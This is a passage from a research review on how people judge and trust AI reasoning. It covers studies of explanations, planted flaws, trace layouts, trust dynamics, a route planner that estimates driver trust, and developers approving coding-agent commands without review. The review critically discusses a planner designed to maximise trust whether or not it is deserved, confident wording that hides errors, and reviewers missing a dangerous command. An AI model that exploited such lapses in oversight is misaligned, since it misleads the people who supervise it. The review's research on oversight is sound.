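All of these rankings are uncertain, because the main results come without significance tests and each group made only about 200 judgements. The 6.6-point gap between the highest and lowest accuracy could easily be due to chance. Even with the best displays, people were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

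The best display also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and people accept answers at the rates in the table. They would accept about 6 fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation than with the one-sided one, but they would also reject about 60 more right answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This might be true for a medical dose, but probably not for a restaurant recommendation.

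Participants also said whether each display helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0% of the time and the full trace only 56.5%, although a different model had written the explanation after the answer was complete. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). Finding a trace unhelpful was a slightly useful warning, since the published figures imply that about 56% of answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. But people seem to have relied on the feeling of understanding far more than this difference justified.

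A larger experiment also casts doubt on explanations written to justify an answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations led people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and accuracy did not change significantly. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision, so they had a chance to discover that a prediction with a convincing explanation could still be wrong.

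### Flawed steps and confident wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in an AI's reasoning to find out which mistakes readers notice. Each of 800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one picture with a short text, and the AI's judgement of whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the AI to make similar ones.

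| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, and trusted the system less when the reasoning contained them. Missing steps were much harder to notice because they leave nothing on the page to object to. This matters in practice because missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined. Some of these omissions may have been harmless, however, since a reader who finds a step too obvious to need stating will reasonably not report its absence as an error.

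People who missed a flaw rated their trust at 3.12, almost the same as for sound reasoning, while those who reported one rated it at 1.99. Trust was also closely correlated with agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82). People may look harder for mistakes when they dislike a verdict, or like it less after finding one, so this doesn't show that agreement makes them careless. Trust was below the middle of the scale even when the reasoning was sound, although Park and colleagues warn of blind trust.

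The reasoning also varied in tone, from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to neutral to confident ("definitely", "obvious"). People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, so a questionnaire about trust alone would have missed its effect on error reporting.

These percentages probably include the sound reasoning, because they average about 46%, while the average for the three kinds of flaw is 58%. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding some real errors. Park and colleagues found the effect strongest for missing steps, which suggests that at least part of the effect was harmful.

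All participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. Readers in ordinary use are not asked this and may notice even less. A more specific question might help. When the researchers used AI models as checkers, the models found 31% of missing steps with a general prompt and 79% with one that described the types of flaw. The rate of false alarms was the same. Given a prompt aimed at missing steps, the models found 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. The researchers did not test specific questions on people.

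### Reorganising the trace

If readers miss errors because traces are long and unstructured, a clearer layout might help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six trace formats in a study of 50 participants recruited in university classes. GPT-5 wrote the traces, and the researchers planted one error in some of them.

With plain step-by-step text, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound traces. When the trace contained a plan followed by the steps to carry it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the planned format (26%) than the plain one (22%), similar to how tidy but flawed plans appealed to people in the errands experiment.

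Each format had at most 50 judgements, split between flawed and sound traces, so the difference in false alarms amounts to about three people. The difference in finding the error is larger and more believable. People shown a format that split the problem into smaller questions found errors almost as often (90.5%) as those shown plain text, but they had the highest rate of false alarms (20.8%), so structure doesn't always make mistakes harder to find.

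In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) reorganised a model's reasoning traces after it had written them. Their software, ReTrace, uses a second language model to sort the steps into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. It has two displays, one showing the phases as four blocks and the other as a timeline. In both, the user can open a summary to see the original text.

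Eighteen people used both ReTrace displays, the timeline and the blocks, as well as the raw trace, with a different problem each time. Their median score for describing the model's strategy was 1.5 out of 2 with ReTrace and 1 with the raw trace. They also found the timeline significantly easier to use than the raw trace, and the blocks less work. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". People were much better at estimating how much of the trace consisted of checking when they used ReTrace, but the display showed them that number. With the timeline, only 8 people could identify the point where the model became confident, compared with 11 with the raw trace and 13 with the blocks.

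Felder and colleagues suggest that such displays calibrate trust, but their experiment could hardly have shown this because the problems were too easy to reveal a difference between the displays. Participants judged whether the final answer was correct, and 94.4% were right with the raw trace, 94.4% with the blocks and 88.9% with the timeline. One problem, which anyone could solve without reading the trace, asks how many clips a girl sold altogether if she sold them to 48 friends in April and half as many in May.

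ReTrace made some patterns in the models' reasoning visible. Checking made up 65.3% of the steps in the clips problem and 88.3% in a reading-comprehension problem, and one participant noticed that the model had solved all three problems before it started checking. Some participants had more doubts after seeing so much rechecking, while most felt more confident because they understood the process. For an easy problem, neither reaction is closely related to whether the answer is right.

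### Linking claims to evidence

PaperTrail, a system for asking questions about scientific papers, gives readers something outside the trace to compare it with, which better organisation doesn't. It splits the AI's answer into claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the papers. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which could help readers notice missing steps, something Park's participants found very hard.

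*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool of the same name with 26 NASA researchers and engineers. Participants had about 20 minutes to improve each of two AI-written drafts about missions to Mars, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary links to source passages for the other. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 (d = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation). Reliance did not differ significantly (0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail).

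Reliance here means how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (word edits / number of words in the longer version)

The calculation ignores common words such as "the" and treats different forms of a word as the same. If a draft has 200 words that count, a researcher who corrects its one false figure scores 0.995 for reliance, while one who rewrites half the draft for style but leaves the false figure scores about 0.5. The score measures how much people edited, not whether they fixed the errors. One participant asked questions to verify the facts and made no edits, which would count as complete reliance.

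The result is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between trust and behaviour than it seems. Time was also limited, and one participant reported relying on the AI more because of this. Others complained that the system was slow. Participants rated PaperTrail as less usable than the ordinary links, and one found it cluttered on a laptop. The analysis also excludes 12 of the 38 participants, for reasons such as rushing or being unable to use the slow system properly. It is unclear whether the drop in trust was justified, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not compare it with the number of errors in the drafts.

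In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowd workers compared pairs of answers, one based on better sources than the other, and said which they trusted more. They chose the better-sourced answer in 84 of 300 cases at first, and in 165 after seeing explanations. These explanations stated the weaker answer's flaw outright, for example that it could not be traced to a source. The experiment shows that people respond to an accurate warning, but a deployed system would first have to detect the flaw. Even with the warnings, people did not choose the better-sourced answer in 135 cases. Some preferred the weaker one because it was clearer or more practical, and others thought sources were irrelevant to subjective questions.

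Martin-Boyle and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues that separated the effects of explanations and sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. A source helps because readers can check the answer against it, whereas an explanation from the same model may repeat the model's mistake.

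### When displayed reasoning helps

Hiding the reasoning would also have drawbacks. Participants in the science experiment did worst when they saw only the answer, and people can't find faulty steps in hidden reasoning. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that 20 volunteers answered questions 29% more accurately, and with more confidence, when a language model explained its conclusions step by step. However, following a model that is usually right would produce the same improvement, so such a gain shows that people got better at telling correct explanations from wrong ones only if they also rejected the wrong ones.

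To help people tell right answers from wrong ones, a display has to look different when the answer is wrong, as the scouting robot's confidence figures often did. A fluent argument for the answer doesn't look different if the model can produce one just as easily for a wrong answer. Including arguments against the answer may restore some of the difference, as the two-sided explanations seem to have done.

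Readers also need something to check the displayed reasoning against and enough time to check it. People judging the ball-moving robot's plans could trace every move. Readers can spot a contradiction by reading both sentences, but they can spot a missing step only if they know what should be there. The managers in the hiring experiment knew what the AI's reasoning left out because the researchers had told them, but they still deferred to the AI too often. Knowing about a gap is apparently not enough if readers have to work out how much it matters.

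Showing reasoning also lets people dispute a particular reason instead of only accepting or rejecting the result, an advantage called contestability. A rejected job applicant could point out that the AI misread their years of experience. The managers in the hiring experiment couldn't do this, since they had no way to tell the AI about personality fit. Chen and colleagues suggest testing systems that let users interrupt the reasoning and raise a factor the AI has missed.

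Correcting a trace is also a rough test of its faithfulness. Suppose the truck's trace says that the bridge is clear, and the supervisor replies that the gang is on it. If the model still recommends the same route across the bridge, the claim that it was clear probably didn't determine the recommendation. A new route is weaker evidence that the trace was faithful, because language models tend to go along with what users tell them.

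## Evidence on trust over time and in everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted one session, which is too short to reveal rare failures. If a truck fails one delivery in 20, about 77% of people who watch 5 deliveries will see no failure, compared with 8% of those who watch 50. People in short experiments therefore depend heavily on what the machine displays, because they have little else to judge it by. With more use, they can compare the displays with the results. A supervisor may learn that a "good" confidence rating is unreliable on foggy nights, or may stop reading the display because the truck nearly always arrives.

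Trust can also fall with longer use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports a survey of students learning to use these assistants. After first trying one in a lecture, 49.3% said their trust had risen and 16.9% said it had fallen. After extended use, 39.4% reported a rise and 36.6% a fall, so a study that ended after the lecture would have understated how often trust fell.

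In other settings, trust grew. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, although they knew it was imperfect. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. They may have discovered what it did well or become used to it. Continued use does not prove trust. An ethnographic study, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), found that people kept using conversational AI despite its errors because they felt it let them do more.

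### Trust across three missions

Participants in the 2016 scouting experiment rated their trust after each of three missions, so we can follow how it changed. *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, appears to reanalyse data from that experiment's faulty-robot groups. It covers 105 people whose robot had the faulty camera and compares two possible signs of trust, how often people followed the robot's advice and how often they made the right decision.

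| Correlation with trust reported after the mission | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the robot's advice | −0.008 | 0.244 | 0.275 |
| Making the right decision | 0.256 | 0.345 | 0.538 |

By the third mission, correct decisions accounted for about 29% of the variation in trust, while following the robot's advice accounted for about 8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend less on believing the robot is right than on knowing when it is right.

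Consistent with this, trust was highest among people who ignored one of the robot's wrong verdicts and then followed the next, correct one. Trust did not differ significantly among the other three patterns (following both, ignoring both, or following only the wrong one). A mistake may therefore do little damage to trust if the person can anticipate it, and a useful confidence figure makes that possible.

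Part of the correlation has a simpler explanation, however. The analysis pools people who saw different messages, and those who saw confidence figures both decided better and trusted more. That alone would produce a correlation, even if decisions and trust were unrelated within each group. Correct decisions also kept people alive in the game, so some participants' trust ratings may reflect how well the mission went.

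### A trust rating people could change at any time

A questionnaire after each mission can't show which event changed someone's trust. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024) used a slider from 0 to 100, placed under the video of a robot arm, that let people rate their trust whenever they liked. Working over the internet, 65 undergraduates told the arm where to put coloured cubes on a rack in a simulated space station. Each did ten trials of four cubes.

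Two programs controlled the arm, and the screen showed the name of the one in use. "Gamma" always put the cube in the right place, while "Echo" put it in the wrong place half the time. The computer chose between them at random for each trial.

People changed their rating during 556 of the 2,061 cube placements they saw. The average change was +16.3 points with Gamma and −14.7 with Echo. Each average covers all the rating changes for that program, so Echo's includes changes made when it got the cube right. Individual changes varied widely, with standard deviations of 32 and 33 points.

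The rises and falls nearly cancel out. Multiplying each average by the number of changes gives about 4,120 points up and 4,450 points down, a net fall of roughly 5 points per person over the whole session. People seem to have moved the slider back and forth as the program changed, instead of gradually building up trust in the arm. The name on the screen probably helped them track each program separately.

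People also tended to move the slider after they had seen the result. At any given moment, they were about seven times as likely to move it after the arm had put the cube down as before, and about ten times as likely for the last cube in a trial. Whether the placement was right made little difference to the timing. When Dekarske and colleagues asked participants afterwards what had changed their trust, 85% of the responses mentioned accuracy or where the cubes went, and 15% mentioned how the robot behaved.

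This is good evidence that people update their trust quickly when results are easy to see. It is not evidence that results matter more than displayed plans or confidence, because the arm displayed neither. It is also unclear why people left the slider alone in 73% of placements, perhaps because their trust hadn't changed or because the next cube was already moving.

People's trust in an AI can depend on the explanations it has already given them. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people trusted an AI less after a longer run of misleading explanations (correlation −0.276) and more after a longer run of correct ones (0.320). An experiment that shows each person only one bad explanation would miss most of this effect.

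### A route planner that estimates trust

If trust changes in a regular way, a machine can try to predict it. A planner can estimate a driver's trust even though it can't observe it. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, built a route planner that does this for a car whose driver can take over at any time.

The planner knows where the car is, what it will meet on the next stretch of road (a pedestrian crossing, an obstacle in the lane or an oncoming truck) and whether the car can cope. Its only evidence about trust is a rating from 1 to 7, which it treats as an imprecise measurement. After each incident, it updates its estimate:

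new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation

α and β depend on the incident, whether the car handled it, and whether the driver took over. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, for example, a trust of 4 would rise to 4.4 on average. To estimate the values, the researchers showed nine simulated incidents to each of 100 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants said whether they would take over, watched what happened and rated their trust again. Trust tended to rise when they left the car in control, and to stay level or fall when they took over.

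A second formula predicts takeovers. If b is the driver's belief that the car will cope, which rises with trust, the chance that the driver leaves it in control is

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = b × (reward for success) + (1 − b) × (reward for failure)

For a pedestrian, the rewards are 3 and −9. When a driver is 90% sure of the car, x is 1.8 and the driver leaves the car in control 86% of the time. When the driver is only 70% sure, x is −0.6 and the driver leaves it in control 35% of the time.

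The planner chooses the route with the highest expected total reward. An empty road earns 5 points. Successfully passing an incident in automated mode earns 3 points for a pedestrian, 2 for an obstacle and 1 for a truck, while passing it manually earns nothing. When the planner did not account for changes in trust, it chose a route with a pedestrian first, then an empty road, an obstacle and a truck. When it did, it put the truck first and the pedestrian last, so the driver would see the car handle something easy before the incident most likely to make them take over.

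Sheng and colleagues compared two routes, one of them trust-based, by testing 22 people in a moving driving simulator, 11 on each route. Those on the trust-based route earned significantly more reward. They also generally had higher average trust and tended to give more favourable answers in a survey about the drive.

The reward result shows only that people took over less, not that they were safer. The simulated car never failed, and both routes are worth 11 points to someone who never takes over, so any difference in reward must come from takeovers. The car also followed a route fixed in advance, regardless of the ratings drivers entered during the trip. Trust on the better route fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian, although the car dealt with both, so seeing a success does not always raise trust.

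### Whether such a system deserves the trust it gains

Drivers who encounter the truck first trust the car more than drivers who encounter the pedestrian first, even though the car is the same. The extra trust was harmless in the simulator because every takeover was unnecessary. In a car that sometimes fails to stop for pedestrians, an easy start could make drivers complacent just before they need to act. The planner would also have no data on how trust changes after a crash, because ethical rules kept crashes out of the videos.

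One reply is that a machine should use its estimate of trust without making trust the goal. Wang and colleagues hope robots will adapt their explanations to their teammates, but they describe trust as only a means to good teamwork. The main version of the route planner partly meets this standard, because it maximises rewards for driving and uses trust only to predict takeovers. With the car in control, the planner gains 3 points if the car handles pedestrians and loses 9 if it fails, so the expected reward is positive only when the chance of success is above 0.75. Below that, the planner scores better when the driver takes over, so maximising reward could favour a route that keeps the driver wary.

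This protection depends entirely on the rewards and the failure rate used in planning. With the published rewards, which were illustrative, the planner would still have the driver leave the driving to the car if it failed with one pedestrian in five. A much larger penalty would fix this, but the car would also need an accurate estimate of its own failure rate.

The reply doesn't work at all for another version of the planner, which is designed to maximise trust on arrival and picks a longer route than it otherwise would to do so. That goal doesn't distinguish deserved trust from undeserved trust. The software that adjusts a car's display until passengers report more trust has the same flaw. Calibrated trust would be a better goal, though it is harder to measure.

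### Checking in real conversations

Unlike experiments, records of ordinary chatbot use show what people do when nobody has asked them to judge or check anything. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to have recorded.

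A language model sorted the users' messages. Asking for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?") counted as checking. Disputing the answer or offering a correction counted as challenging, whether or not the user was right. Carrying on without doing either counted as accepting. Biswas and Lin excluded messages that did not respond to a checkable claim, which left 368,644 pairs. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them.

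That figure is approximate. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging ones, but only 81% of the accepting ones, and some of the disagreements may be checks that the model missed. Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. Someone who had questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this difference arose because users in some conversations were more sceptical throughout, and one doubt did not usually lead to a long series of others.

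Several features of the answers were associated with more checking and challenging. In the table, a ratio of 1.83 means that if users made 10 checks per 100 acceptances without the feature, they made about 18 with it. The ratios adjust for topic, model and answer length, among other things.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
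| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reasoning trace | 1.21 (not significant) | 1.28 |
| Appeal to research or experts | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The reasoning-trace figures obscure a difference between the collections. Users challenged answers with traces more often than answers without them in ShareChat (1.50), but less often in WildChat (0.86). The two collections have different users and models, so generalizing from either figure would be unwise. The data also record only that a trace was saved with the answer, and the user may never have opened it.

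Uncertain wording had a clearer pattern in technical help, where it was associated with slightly more checking (1.08) and less challenging (0.86). Designers would hope for this, since an admission of doubt should lead users to check an answer more than dispute it. But none of these ratios can show that a feature caused the user's reaction. A difficult question may produce both an uncertain answer and a doubtful user, and people may react to a refusal because they didn't get what they asked for. Only a randomised experiment could separate these explanations.

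The records also can't show what users believed. Someone who continues the conversation may have looked the answer up elsewhere, or may doubt it but not care. Someone who gives up on the chatbot sends no further message, so the data leave out that reaction. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may trust the model quite a lot, since they are relying on it to check itself. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a collection of conversations in which users also reported their thoughts about individual messages, though reporting their thoughts may make people more critical than usual.

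Even users who wanted to check the answers had little to check them against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

### Whether people read what they approve

Coding agents show more directly whether people read intermediate outputs, because developers have to approve plans and commands. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners about plans. Six skimmed them, limited their reading time or skipped past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the code line by line, while another barely reviewed the code because they had already read the plan.

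Skipping the plan can therefore be reasonable when the work is reversible and the developer checks the result thoroughly, since reading the plan may then add little. But skipping it can also lose more time than it saves. One practitioner estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes later.

People seem to examine plans more closely than individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3% of its requests for permission. Most commands are probably harmless, so a low rejection rate could be appropriate. To test this, a research company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more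 requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. But developers report similar behavior. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% and 43%), perhaps because heavy users both hear about more problems and face more requests.

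Attention also declines over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, they approved more changes, and their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment fewer per review, while those with a stable approval rate commented about as much as before.

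Better agents could explain this, since good code needs fewer comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tested part of that explanation by separating a reviewer's experience from the calendar date. Approval rose with experience but hardly at all with the date. Approval of code written by people showed no similar trend over the same months, which makes general leniency unlikely. The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which tasks to give the agents. Neither analysis establishes whether the later approvals let through more faults.

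A better layout can lead people to spend longer reviewing a plan. Waypoint, the tool that Felder and colleagues built after their interviews, marks the agent's assumptions and decisions and lets the developer comment on each one. Sixteen people used it for one task and an ordinary planning mode for another. Reviewing and revising the plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. Participants asked for tests or evidence more often (20 times compared with 6), and their trust rose from 3.25 to 3.81 out of 5. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan.

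Fifteen of the 16 participants said that Waypoint helped them understand better what the agent would do, but their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly with and without it. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The added trust may still have been deserved, because when the researchers had agents carry out the accepted plans, the agents fulfilled 31 of the 33 commitments that participants had added with Waypoint, compared with 11 of 18 without it.
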